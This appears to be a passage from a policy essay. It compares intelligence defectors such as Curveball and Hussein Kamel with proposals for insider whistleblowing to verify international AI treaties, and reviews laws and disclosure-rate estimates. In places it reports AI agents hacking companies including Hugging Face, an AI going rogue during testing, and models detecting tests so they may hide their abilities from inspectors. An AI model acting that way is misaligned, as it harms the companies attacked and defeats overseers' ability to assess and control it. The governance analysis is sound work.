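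Curveball still insisted in 2005 that his story was true. He later told the BBC that he had made up the crucial evidence, according to RNZ's *US source admits lying over Iraq's WMDs* (2012). His motive is less certain. CIA officials thought he only wanted to stay in Germany, but when CBS News asked him in 2011 whether he had helped to remove Saddam Hussein, he agreed that he had. The CIA officials' explanation fits his behavior better, because he largely stopped cooperating after Germany granted him asylum in 2001. By 2011 he also had a reason to prefer a more heroic account of what he had done.

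### Why the story was plausible

Iraq had hidden a biological weapons program in the past. For four years after the 1991 Gulf War, it told UN inspectors that it had done only limited research. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), Iraq admitted on July 1, 1995 that it had produced biological agents, but denied putting them in weapons. In August it admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. American agencies had badly underestimated the program before the Gulf War, and analysts did not want to repeat the mistake.

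The discovery of Biopreparat had also shown that outsiders could miss a large program, but the commission traced the analysts' suspicions mainly to their experience with Iraq.

Even the idea of using trucks predated Curveball. A UN inspector had speculated in 1992 that Iraq might be using mobile plants, and inspectors later found Iraqi military documents that discussed mobile fermentation. In 1994, acting on an Israeli tip, inspectors stopped some ice cream trucks in Baghdad but found only ice cream in them.

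By 2002, analysts were treating the failure to find the plants as evidence that Iraq was hiding them. A CIA memorandum said that years of fruitless searches "indicate they are well hidden". Concealment was a reasonable possibility given Iraq's record, but the searches should still have made it seem somewhat less likely that the plants existed. The CIA later acknowledged, in a review quoted by Time, that once a country has proved to be an effective deceiver, that knowledge strongly influences how analysts read everything else.

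The number of asylum seekers should also have made the agencies more careful. Several hundred Iraqis were seeking asylum in Germany each month. A former Defense Intelligence Agency official who had helped question about 50 of them said that most of what they offered was "garbage" and that they were good at telling interviewers what they wanted to hear. If enough people have a reason to invent something, one of them will probably invent a detailed and technically sensible story, and intelligence officers will notice that one.

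### Hussein Kamel, who told the truth and was doubted

General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, left Baghdad for Jordan on August 7, 1995. Iraq had admitted to producing biological agents five weeks earlier, after inspectors confronted it with records of suspicious imports, although people often credit Kamel with exposing the program.

Kamel's departure did lead Iraq to disclose much more. The government claimed that he had been hiding information without its knowledge and invited the inspectors back. On August 17 it admitted to the filled weapons, and on August 20 the inspectors obtained a large cache of documents. Their chief, Rolf Ekeus, did not meet Kamel until August 22, so Iraq had made these disclosures because it feared what Kamel would say. Biopreparat's managers had responded to Pasechnik's defection by destroying evidence, but there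 were no foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union at the time.

Nikita Smidovich, the Soviet diplomat who had once doubted Alibek's pesticide story, was by then a UN inspector and took notes at the meeting. In UNSCOM's *Note for the File*, he recorded Kamel saying that "nothing remained" of the biological weapons. Kamel also said that he had ordered the destruction of all the chemical weapons, but that Iraq had kept missile blueprints, production molds and two launchers. He confirmed the inspectors' suspicion that one document was a forgery, and called another Iraqi émigré a professional liar.

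Postwar investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical and biological weapons in 1991. But Ekeus told the BBC that he had not believed Kamel's claim that they had been destroyed. He had good reason to be cautious, because Iraq had destroyed the weapons secretly, in violation of a UN resolution, and could not prove how many there had been. Iraq had also declared that it had destroyed 89 missiles when it had destroyed only 83, to hide the fact that it was making its own engines. Kamel was also inconsistent about whether Iraq destroyed the weapons before or after the inspectors arrived.

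Tim Dowse, a senior British intelligence official, told the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, that there was some doubt whether Kamel was as well placed to know about the chemical weapons as about the biological ones. This doubt is hard to reconcile with Kamel's statement that he gave the order himself.

Kamel's motives were a reason to take him more seriously. He told the inspectors that he would work against Saddam's government, and saying that the weapons still existed would have been a better way to get foreign help with that. He might have wanted to make his own record look better, but he also volunteered that Iraq was hiding launchers.

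Officials made more use of what Kamel said about the past. According to Democracy Now!, President Bush mentioned him in October 2002 while arguing for action against Iraq. The public learned that Kamel had also said the weapons were gone only when Newsweek obtained the record of his interview, shortly before the invasion. By then nobody could ask him about it, because Saddam's supporters had killed him after he returned to Iraq in 1996.

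### What could have separated true from false?

The table compares Curveball with Kamel and the two most important Soviet defectors.

| | Pasechnik | Alibek | Hussein Kamel | Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified position | Yes, institute director | Yes, deputy head of Biopreparat | Yes, head of weapons programs | No |
| Access for questioning | British officials, for months | American officials, for about a year | UN inspectors, for three hours in Amman | Germans for 20 months, but no American interrogation until 2004 |
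| Independent witnesses | None known to the public at first; later Alibek, partly independent | Pasechnik, Popov and Domaradsky | Few before 2003 | Three apparent ones, all unreliable or unconfirmed |
| Physical checks | Visits to his institute and others in 1991 supported him | Inspection of Stepnogorsk in 1995 supported him | Inspectors could not fully account for the destroyed weapons | Photographs in 2001 and an inspection in 2003 contradicted him |
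| Documents | None known at first; Soviet papers later supported him | None known at first; Soviet papers later supported much of his account | Iraqi papers confirmed past programs but not full destruction | Papers showed interest in mobile plants; his personnel file later refuted him |
| Fit with expectations | Partial: the program was larger and more strategic than expected | Close, after Pasechnik | Poor on destruction | Very close |

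Documents were of little help in checking these sources at the time. Neither Soviet defector is known to have brought any, and the best Soviet papers became public decades later. Curveball's personnel file eventually settled whether he was credible, but it was in Baghdad, where analysts could not get it at the time.

Curveball had more apparent support in 2002 than Pasechnik had when he arrived in Britain, so counting witnesses would have wrongly favored Curveball. The agencies needed to ask whether Curveball's supporters were honest and independent of one another. They had already declared one of them a fabricator.

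Long questioning was not enough either, since the Germans questioned Curveball over 20 months and still officially stood by him. The CIA officer who discredited his story in 2004 had photographs that Curveball could not explain. Alibek's questioners could similarly check his account against Pasechnik's answers.

Curveball's drinking, moods and demands for money were less damning than they look now, because genuine defectors can also be frightened, unhappy and short of money. Pasechnik and Alibek needed protection too. It was more suspicious that Curveball changed his story after he reached the refugee center, though a real weapons engineer might have hidden his work from immigration officials at first.

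Curveball's listeners should have given little weight to how closely his story fit their expectations, because someone who wants asylum has a reason to tell people what they expect to hear. A surprising story is not necessarily more reliable, though. Kamel surprised his listeners and was right, while Alibek's surprising claim about germ warheads on the SS-18 missile was probably wrong.

Checking whether a source had really held his position was a much better test. Officials could confirm who Pasechnik, Alibek and Kamel were, but they had only Curveball's word for his role. This did not prove he was lying. The CIA believed Iraq would kill his family if it identified him, so inspectors could not simply ask his former employer about him. The agencies could still have kept the wording of December 2000, when they attributed the claim to a single source and said they could not confirm it.

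The wall at Djerf al Nadaf was the best evidence against Curveball's account available before the war, and it could be checked without naming him. Curveball had said that trucks entered and left the building at either end, but photographs showed that the wall would have blocked them. This was stronger evidence than a failed search for the trucks, which could have been moved. Analysts who thought the wall might be temporary could have looked for it in photographs from other dates. Inspectors who visited in February 2003 found it solid and six feet high.

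## What part would insiders play in proposed AI treaties?

Pasechnik, Alibek and Mirzayanov all defied their government by speaking, and none of them had an official place to report a treaty violation. Several proposals for AI treaties, which would be agreements between states to limit the development or use of advanced AI, would create one. AI workers could report violations to a foreign or international body, and those who did would receive protection and sometimes money. The proposals call these people whistleblowers, although a treaty would authorize their reports.

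### An idea from the 1950s

In the 1950s, the American arms control analyst Lewis Bohn suggested that a disarmament treaty could draw on what people know as well as what inspectors can find. A government may be able to hide a weapon from inspectors, but not from the people who build it. Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, took up the idea under the name "inspection by the people" in *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), which he edited. The book included an international poll on whether people would report forbidden weapons work. The answers were weak evidence of what people would do, because saying yes to a pollster carries no risk.

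In the early 1990s Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, proposed that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should require every member to pass a law giving its citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority. He called this "societal verification". He gave scientists and engineers a special role because a secret program would have to recruit some of them. The German judge Dieter Deiseroth reviewed the idea in 2000 and concentrated on the legal obstacles. A duty to report would have little effect if employers could fire citizens, or governments could jail them, for carrying it out.

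The term is now used more loosely. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, applies it to a public database of news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and leaks about AI. Researchers could build one without any government's consent, but it would contain only what somebody had already made public.

### Why inspection alone may not be acceptable

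The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why states often reject agreements that would benefit both sides. Each state needs to see enough of the other's activities to detect cheating, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war. Put simply, if detecting cheating requires more access than one of them can safely allow, there is no agreement that both can accept.

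In early 1963, for example, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists did not set either number, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections were also a chance to spy. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Similarly, Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared they would learn about the forces protecting his government and help his enemies attack it, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford University.

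The problem could be severe for AI because the same data center may run commercial products, permitted research and military programs. An inspector checking the size of one training run might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they are. Daley notes that the answers could reveal how quickly the country can mobilize its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

An insider can reveal that his employer is hiding a large training run, without the need for foreign inspectors to enter the building, but he can also reveal far more than an inspector would see. Harack and colleagues warn that someone who defects to the other side could give away every important secret he knows. A state that refuses inspections because it fears spying has no obvious reason to welcome a program that encourages its engineers to talk to foreigners. The more careful proposals therefore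 restrict what an insider may say.

Computer programs may offer a better way to check known data centers. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes methods that let one party run an agreed test on its private data and prove the result to another without showing the data. Both sides can examine the test's code beforehand to make sure it keeps only the result, which they cannot do with a person's memory. But such a test can only run on computers that a state has declared or someone else has found, so insiders would be most valuable for finding the rest.

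### Who would report, and what they would say

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of ten ways to detect secret data centers or training runs. Whistleblowers are second on the list, after satellites and other remote sensors. Employees, contractors and local residents could report suspicious activity. The paper classes whistleblowers as national technical means, although they are not sensors, because a country can seek their reports without the suspected violator's permission.

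Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the fullest design for insider reporting in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND. They want people to report forbidden AI work, false declarations, and attempts to defeat other checks, such as tampering with chips. They count 287 people credited by the company on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 on Google's Gemini. The companies defined contributors differently and probably left out many others who might notice a violation, such as the people who build and maintain data centers. But people credited on a model don't necessarily know everything about it, so the counts may include some who could not describe a violation.

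An employee may also hold useful evidence without knowing it. Suppose a company declares that it used 10,000 chips for a project, and an engineer who worked on it remembers 30,000. He may not realize anything is wrong until he sees the declaration.

Baker and colleagues suggest a simple way to show it to him without giving secrets to the verifier, the body that checks compliance:

1. The inspected state loads its declarations onto a personal computer, including details such as training code and how much computing power each project received.
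2. The employee reads the parts about his own work. Representatives of both sides stay in the room, but neither can see the screen or keyboard.
3. The verifier takes away only a short digital fingerprint of the files, to check that they match what the state has declared elsewhere.
4. The employee tells the verifier whether the declarations fit what he knows.

Both governments would agree in advance on what an insider may disclose. He could describe a violation in general terms and say where to look for evidence, but he could not hand over code, data or the model itself. The governments would also agree on what the verifier may ask, so that employees could tell their own government if the verifier pressed them for trade secrets.

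AI systems may eventually do much of the work that these employees do now. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A government could remove that behavior, but it would need a person to do so, and that person could become a witness.

### Reaching the verifier

Ordinary secure communication may not be enough, because it does not help someone whose government has put a camera in his office or tampered with his computer. Baker and colleagues would instead have the inspected state regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long visit would not reveal who had something to report.

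Sending everyone would be impractical for some companies. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud computing business each have around 100,000 employees, so a treaty would have to cover only the most relevant ones. A cheating state could leave people off the list or send impostors. The verifier could compare the list with scientific publications and social media, and test whether visitors know what their jobs require. An impostor could also reveal the deception, although the state would presumably pick people it trusted.

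Harack and colleagues consider an even stricter version. Each visitor to a neutral building would answer only yes or no, and the verifier and the inspected state would both see only the combined result. This would reveal almost nothing except whether someone had reported a violation, but it would also leave the verifier with little to investigate.

False alarms would be a problem too. As an invented example, suppose 200 employees visit, no violation exists, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of reporting one anyway, through malice or confusion. The chance of at least one false report is then 33 percent. If the verifier acts only on two or more reports, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 6 percent, but a report from a single honest witness is no longer enough. A detailed report from one person is easier to check than a "yes", but more likely to expose the person who made it.

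### Protection and rewards

The proposals call for protecting whistleblowers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend guaranteed asylum and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. Harack and colleagues suggest letting whistleblowers and their families settle permanently in a neutral country.

Most proposals also suggest paying whistleblowers, usually on the model of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The SEC gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information helps it collect, and its program has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. After three people reported that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, the bank agreed in 2016 to pay $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. *Verifying Restrictions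 on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) calls the program a direct model for AI treaties. But the SEC funds its awards with money collected from violators. A treaty body that caught a government cheating might collect nothing, so its members would have to fund the rewards in advance.

Money and asylum also give people a reason to invent violations, as Curveball did. Baker and colleagues would therefore pay only after someone had independently confirmed the allegation. Asylum is harder to make conditional, because a genuine whistleblower may need to leave before anyone can check his story.

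*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that the whistleblowers seemed to have at least partly moral reasons in at least 87 percent of its cases. Employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67 percent of the cases, and only 13 percent of the whistleblowers sought anonymity. This suggests that protection from retaliation may matter more than secrecy or money. But anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become the subjects of case studies, and the figures leave out people who were too frightened to report, whom a new program would most need to persuade.

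Scher also proposes that national leaders tell their officials that secret AI work is a serious offense, even when a superior orders it. He cites a precedent from 1973, when CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's legal powers. He also suggests having at least five employees from different divisions periodically sign statements that their organization is doing no forbidden research, though he admits this would not stop a highly competent cheater.

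### What a report would set in motion

The proposals give much less detail about what would happen after an insider reports a violation. A report might lead to interviews, which Scher and Thiergart would hold in neutral places with guarantees of privacy and safety. Scher also suggests international search warrants, approved by a judge whose appointment the host country had accepted, and surprise inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. No member of that convention has ever requested one, so governments may not use a right to inspect even when they have it. Daley calls for a rapid procedure with penalties agreed in advance, because it would be too late to learn about a forbidden model after someone had trained and copied it.

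Outsiders may sometimes be able to check an insider's report without entering a building. In 2025 a self-described employee of the Chinese company Huawei alleged in an anonymous post that a team there had repeatedly passed off competitors' models as its own work. A group called HonestAGI had compared a published Huawei model with one from Alibaba and found a correlation of 0.927 between their internal numbers, when similar models rarely exceed 0.7. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025), Huawei acknowledged only that it had drawn on open-source work. The comparison supports the allegation about that model, though the anonymous writer could have read it before posting. Outsiders could not run such a comparison on a model that a government kept secret.

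An insider's report would have the gravest consequences under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organization that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require monitoring of AI chips and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. Its supporters would punish violations with measures ranging from sanctions to destroying a country's AI infrastructure. A false report could therefore help start a war, so such a treaty would need much better corroboration than one that only provides for warnings.

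### Would it work against a secret state project?

A government could sign the institute's treaty and continue in secret. The institute's researchers answer that a large project needs many advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and that inspectors could track most of them from the factory onward. They also think few people are critical to progress in AI, so a verifier could concentrate on them. Whistleblowers, satellites and audits would help find what the chip monitoring missed. The researchers accept that some chips would escape monitoring, and they rely on the threat of severe punishment to deter states from using them.

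Research is the weak point because it needs far fewer chips than training a leading model. Scher, who also works at the institute, cites an estimate that developers used the computing power of fewer than eight high-end chips to produce about half of the innovations behind two recent models. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of computers that small. He concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect covert projects.

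Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful. A government can hide a project from everyone in the reporting program, staff it with loyal people, and threaten their families in private. The verifier would have to prove that none of this had happened, which is nearly impossible. They expect whistleblower programs to be useful in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not for armies or secret government projects. Baker and colleagues take a middle position, calling the programs' effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are.

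Scher's conclusion is partly compatible with this, because he is comparing whistleblowers with other methods, and whistleblowers could be among the best ways to find a secret project and still fail most of the time. Scher and Thiergart go further and call whistleblower programs "likely to be effective", even though they assume that the violator is a well-resourced state. They base this largely on precedent and on their estimate that governments could set the programs up in less than a year. But the precedent they and others rely on comes mostly from companies, which cannot imprison their employees or stop them from leaving the country.

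### The laws that exist now

Today's whistleblower laws were also written with companies in mind. Most leading American AI developers are based in California, where a general labor law already forbids employers to punish workers for reporting a violation of any law to a government agency or within the company. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* identifies the main gap, which is that the law does not protect workers who report a serious danger that breaks no law. Broad nondisclosure agreements can also frighten people into silence, even when a court might refuse to enforce them. In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it or lose equity they had already earned. The company apologized and promised to drop the terms.

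California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills the gap. It protects employees of leading AI developers who report violations of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", which broadly means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and the largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across a hidden training run might have to rely on the older law.

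The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would apply nationwide. It would protect employees who report security weaknesses or threats to public safety, either to the government or within their company. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, with double back pay. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

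In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act by developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the act. But the act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

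All three measures concern reports about companies to the authorities that govern them. They would help with a treaty if a company broke the treaty's rules and the government wanted to know, but would be of little use if the government itself was running the secret project. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, about 75 percent of the people who received SEC awards in the 2021 fiscal year had first raised their concerns inside their organization, but an insider who did that in a secret state project would be alerting the violator.

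American law does not protect people who take such reports to a foreign verifier either. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets when reporting a suspected violation of the law, but only in confidence to an American official or a lawyer. Employees of US intelligence agencies can take classified concerns to an inspector general or, under set procedures, to Congress. Giving the same information to another country's inspectors would usually be a crime. An AI treaty that relied on insiders to expose secret state projects would therefore need something like Rotblat's proposal, in which each government changes its secrecy laws so that citizens can report their government to foreigners.

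## Do the lessons of the Soviet cases carry over to AI?

The Soviet cases are a good guide to how a government might keep the staff of a secret AI project quiet. They apply poorly to today's AI companies, where employees already criticize their employers in public, and they offer no precedent for a project in which AI systems do much of the research.

### How long would outsiders wait?

The rough estimate based on Pasechnik's defection is that Biopreparat's fully informed staff made one major disclosure per 3,400 person-years. If a government hid an AI project in which 500 people knew what the work was for, and they made disclosures at the same rate, outsiders would wait about seven years on average for one of them to talk (3,400 / 500 = 6.8).

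A project of that size is realistic. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to developing leading models. One of the MIRI researchers guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped work, progress in the algorithms behind those models would slow to perhaps a third of its current rate.

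If asylum, legal protection and open borders made each person twenty times as likely to talk, the average wait would fall to about four months. The last two rows of the table use the two ends of the 95 percent range for Biopreparat's rate.

| 500 informed staff | At Biopreparat's rate | At twenty times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a first disclosure | 6.8 years | 4 months |
| Chance of a disclosure within a year | 14 percent | 95 percent |
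| Average wait, fast end of the range | 1.2 years | 3 weeks |
| Average wait, slow end of the range | 270 years | 13.5 years |

The factor of twenty is an assumption, and probably a generous one. Grimes's highest leak rate, which he drew from American scandals, was one per 4,100 person-years. That is slightly lower than Biopreparat's rate, even though the Americans had a free press and could leave the country. Both figures are rough, but comparing them gives no evidence that open borders alone make people much more likely to leak. Most of the assumed increase would have to come from protection, which nobody has tested on the staff of a secret state project.

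Seven years is a long time in AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks they can reliably complete on their own. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, that length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes. At Biopreparat's rate, if a government had started a secret 500-person project that month, the chance that anyone would have disclosed it by December 2026 would be only about one in three.

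Other governments would then need time to act. Fifteen months passed between Pasechnik's defection and the first foreign visits to Biopreparat's institutes, long enough for nearly four doublings at the current pace. Getting people to talk within four months would achieve little if the treaty's members took another year to send inspectors.

Disclosures also tend to cluster, which an average doesn't show. Biopreparat's three known defectors of the period all left within about three years of each other, and people in AI have also spoken up in bursts. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, hacked into several companies, including the software company Hugging Face. More than a thousand employees of top AI companies then signed an open letter in July calling for slower development, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's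 commitment to safety* (2026). An accident inside a secret project might prompt several people to talk at once, while a project that ran smoothly could stay hidden far longer than the average.

### What people give up by speaking

Soviet insiders risked prison, and the defectors lost their country. Employees of American AI companies mostly risk money and careers.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026 and left the industry. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He kept his equity in OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, but since he criticized both companies, a wish to help OpenAI is a poor explanation for what he did.

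Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, publicly agreed with Coxon. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger wrote this while still working there, whereas Mirzayanov's superiors got rid of him within months of his first article.

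David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit that autumn and explained why in *The Atlantic*. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), he argued that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He wanted AI companies to plan slowly and build in layers of backup, as nuclear power plants do. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems and working more with outside testers.

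These were public warnings, not reports that anyone had broken a treaty. Axios called Coxon a whistleblower, but he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. Robinson pointed to OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing, which was already public. Their departures are good evidence that some people in AI will give up money or a job on principle, but much weaker evidence that someone would face prison to reveal the location of a classified data center.

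Even at a company, talking to outsiders can be risky. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was the technical contact for an outside investigation of it by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Balesni and Korbak said OpenAI told them they were fired for communicating with outside safety groups. Wang said she was told it was for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the email for work and could not get the company to remove it.

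All three called the reasons pretexts and warned that the firings were frightening their former colleagues. OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told CBS News that its own investigation had confirmed this (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. But whichever account is true, employees who think they might be fired for talking to an approved outside investigator will be more careful about what they say. This supports the proposal to agree in advance on what an insider may disclose.

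Insiders at private companies can also have reason to fear speaking out. Four of the 30 whistleblowers in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* received death threats, and three of those four worked for private companies. The paper drew its cases from lists of notable whistleblowers, so threats are probably less common among whistleblowers in general.

A secret government AI project could discourage reporting with both the high pay of a technology company and the secrecy laws of a weapons program. A member of MIRI's team expects that under a ban, social pressure would keep many researchers away from illegal projects. If so, the people who did join would be unusually committed to the work and less likely than the average AI researcher to report it.

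### What could confirm a report?

Suppose an engineer tells a treaty's inspectors that her government is secretly training a forbidden model. The physical parts of her account would be the easiest to check. If she named a building and the weeks when its computers were busy, satellites might have recorded heat from its cooling equipment, and the local utility might have records of its electricity use. If the building had been cold in those weeks, that would count heavily against her, as the wall at Djerf al Nadaf should have counted against Curveball.

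These checks could show that many computers were running but not what they were doing. To learn that, inspectors would need internal records. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records, and NPR reports that their findings helped show how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved. But the investigators called their work brief, and OpenAI had chosen to give them access. A government hiding a violation would be more likely to destroy the evidence, as Biopreparat did, and it can delete files much faster than it can strip a laboratory.

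A claim about what a model can do would be even harder to confirm. The government could hand inspectors a weaker model. Even the right model might not show its full ability, because models can now detect when they are being tested and reason about it, according to what Coxon told Mills. Test results that the project itself recorded and dated would be better evidence. But under the rules that Baker and colleagues propose, an insider might only be able to tell inspectors where to look for those results.

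Some honest reports would be mistaken because the rule on research is vague. MIRI's researchers admit they do not yet have a good working definition of the research their draft treaty would restrict. An engineer might sincerely report a colleague for work the government considers ordinary product development. The Biological Weapons Convention had the same weakness because it defined violations by purpose.

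Enforcement could also create false reports. Scher suggests sting operations in which agents try to recruit researchers for an illegal project, to catch those willing to join. An honest researcher who refused might report the offer to inspectors, and the sting would then look like evidence of a secret project. Governments could avoid this by telling inspectors about their stings in confidence, but a cheating government could then pass off a real recruitment drive as a sting. Scher also suggests research into lie detection, but even a perfect lie detector would not catch someone who believed a false story, as Alibek probably did when he passed on the rumor about glanders in Afghanistan.

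A planted report is a harder problem, because a rival government might invent a violation to get inspectors into a competitor's data centers. Checking that the source held the job he claimed would have exposed Curveball, but it would not expose a real employee whom a foreign intelligence service had paid to lie. Inspectors would have to test details that he could not have found in public or received from his handlers. Until independent evidence supported his story, it would be sensible to ask questions or request an inspection, and to leave punishment for later.

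### Visible buildings, hidden work

A large data center, like the Krasnoyarsk radar, is too big to move and takes a long time to build. It also needs so much power and cooling that satellites can usually find it. But the radar's position and direction were themselves the violation, whereas a data center can be anywhere, and what matters is what its computers are doing. Photographs reveal no more about that than they did about the work inside Biopreparat's institutes. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot reliably learn what another state is computing without its cooperation.

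Size still limits what a government can hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that hiding computing power equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, would be difficult, though nobody could rule it out completely. Of 20.2 million chips produced, 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them. Further tracing would probably leave about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A MIRI researcher guesses that even under a working treaty, the equivalent of 10,000 to 500,000 H100s would escape monitoring, though the number should fall as old chips wear out.

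Even the low end of that guess is enough for a lot of forbidden work. MIRI's draft would require developers to report any training run that uses more than 10²² operations, along with its code. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at 40 percent of that speed would pass the threshold in about 42 minutes. Research often needs much less. A government could also spread a training run over several small sites, which Harack and colleagues assume will soon be possible with little loss of efficiency.

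Tests that keep a state's data private could make insiders less necessary at declared sites. Harack and colleagues expect that a few years of serious effort could make it possible to verify compliance with rules about what data centers compute. One of their schemes would combine special hardware at each site with a data center that both sides trust. Nobody had anything comparable for biological work in the 1980s.

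### Open and closed states

All the recent departures were from American companies. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day, while Pasechnik's story took more than three years to reach the public. A government that controls the press and the borders could block such an announcement and keep the researcher from leaving. It could also hold the researcher's passport or threaten relatives who stayed behind.

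The two disclosure rates could therefore apply to different members of the same treaty. A secret project in an open country with strong protections might be disclosed in four months, while one of the same size in a closed country stayed hidden for seven years. Officials in the open country would have reason to object to a treaty that relied mainly on insiders, since it would expose their own cheating much faster than their rival's. The gap may be smaller for military work, because open countries also have classified programs and imprison people for revealing them.

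### Fewer people to talk

MIRI's researchers wrote that AI systems were not yet good enough to drive AI research, and warned that a ban would become harder to check once they were. Anthropic's figures from 2026 suggest that AI systems are beginning to reach that point. In an internal experiment, the company compared Claude's judgment about the next step with human researchers' judgment at difficult points in real research sessions. The two matched 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web.

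Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). At that speed, as a rough guide, a project would still have needed more than half its staff to keep its old pace. Halving the number of informed people to 250 would lengthen the average wait at Biopreparat's rate from seven years to about 14.

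Anthropic thinks a much larger change is likely, in which people still set the direction of research but a firm of 100 can do the work of 10,000. By that ratio, five people could run the 500-person project. At Biopreparat's rate, outsiders would wait an average of 680 years for one of them to talk, and even at twenty times that rate they would wait 34 years. These figures are not forecasts, since five people differ too much from one another for an average rate to mean much. But a government could choose five people for their loyalty and watch all of them, which it could hardly do with 500.

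Anonymity would also protect insiders less. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) proposes a way for whistleblowers to credibly deny that they reported wrongdoing, because other explanations remain possible. But if only five people knew the secret, each of them would be an obvious suspect.

However, each remaining insider would make a better witness. Someone who supervises AI systems doing the work of a hundred researchers must understand much more of the project than a junior virologist at Koltsovo did, so that one person could describe nearly all of it.

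According to The Decoder, Anthropic also describes a more extreme future in which AI systems improve themselves at a pace limited only by computing power. Such a project might have almost no human researchers to report it. But every additional chip would speed it up, so its owners would be tempted to build a data center large enough for satellites to find.

### Why insiders may matter more

AI research leaves even less for a satellite to photograph than biological research did. A biological weapons institute needed animals, fermenters and test sites, while a useful AI experiment may need only a few chips in an ordinary office. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* argues that employees and contractors are likely to be the first to notice many of the risks of advanced AI. They may be the only people who notice the risks of a small research project.

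AI researchers may also have a stronger motive to speak. Hubinger and many others in the field believe AI might kill its builders too. If so, a researcher who reported a secret project would be protecting his own family, and the Soviet scientists' excuse, that the other side was doing the same, would be less comforting.

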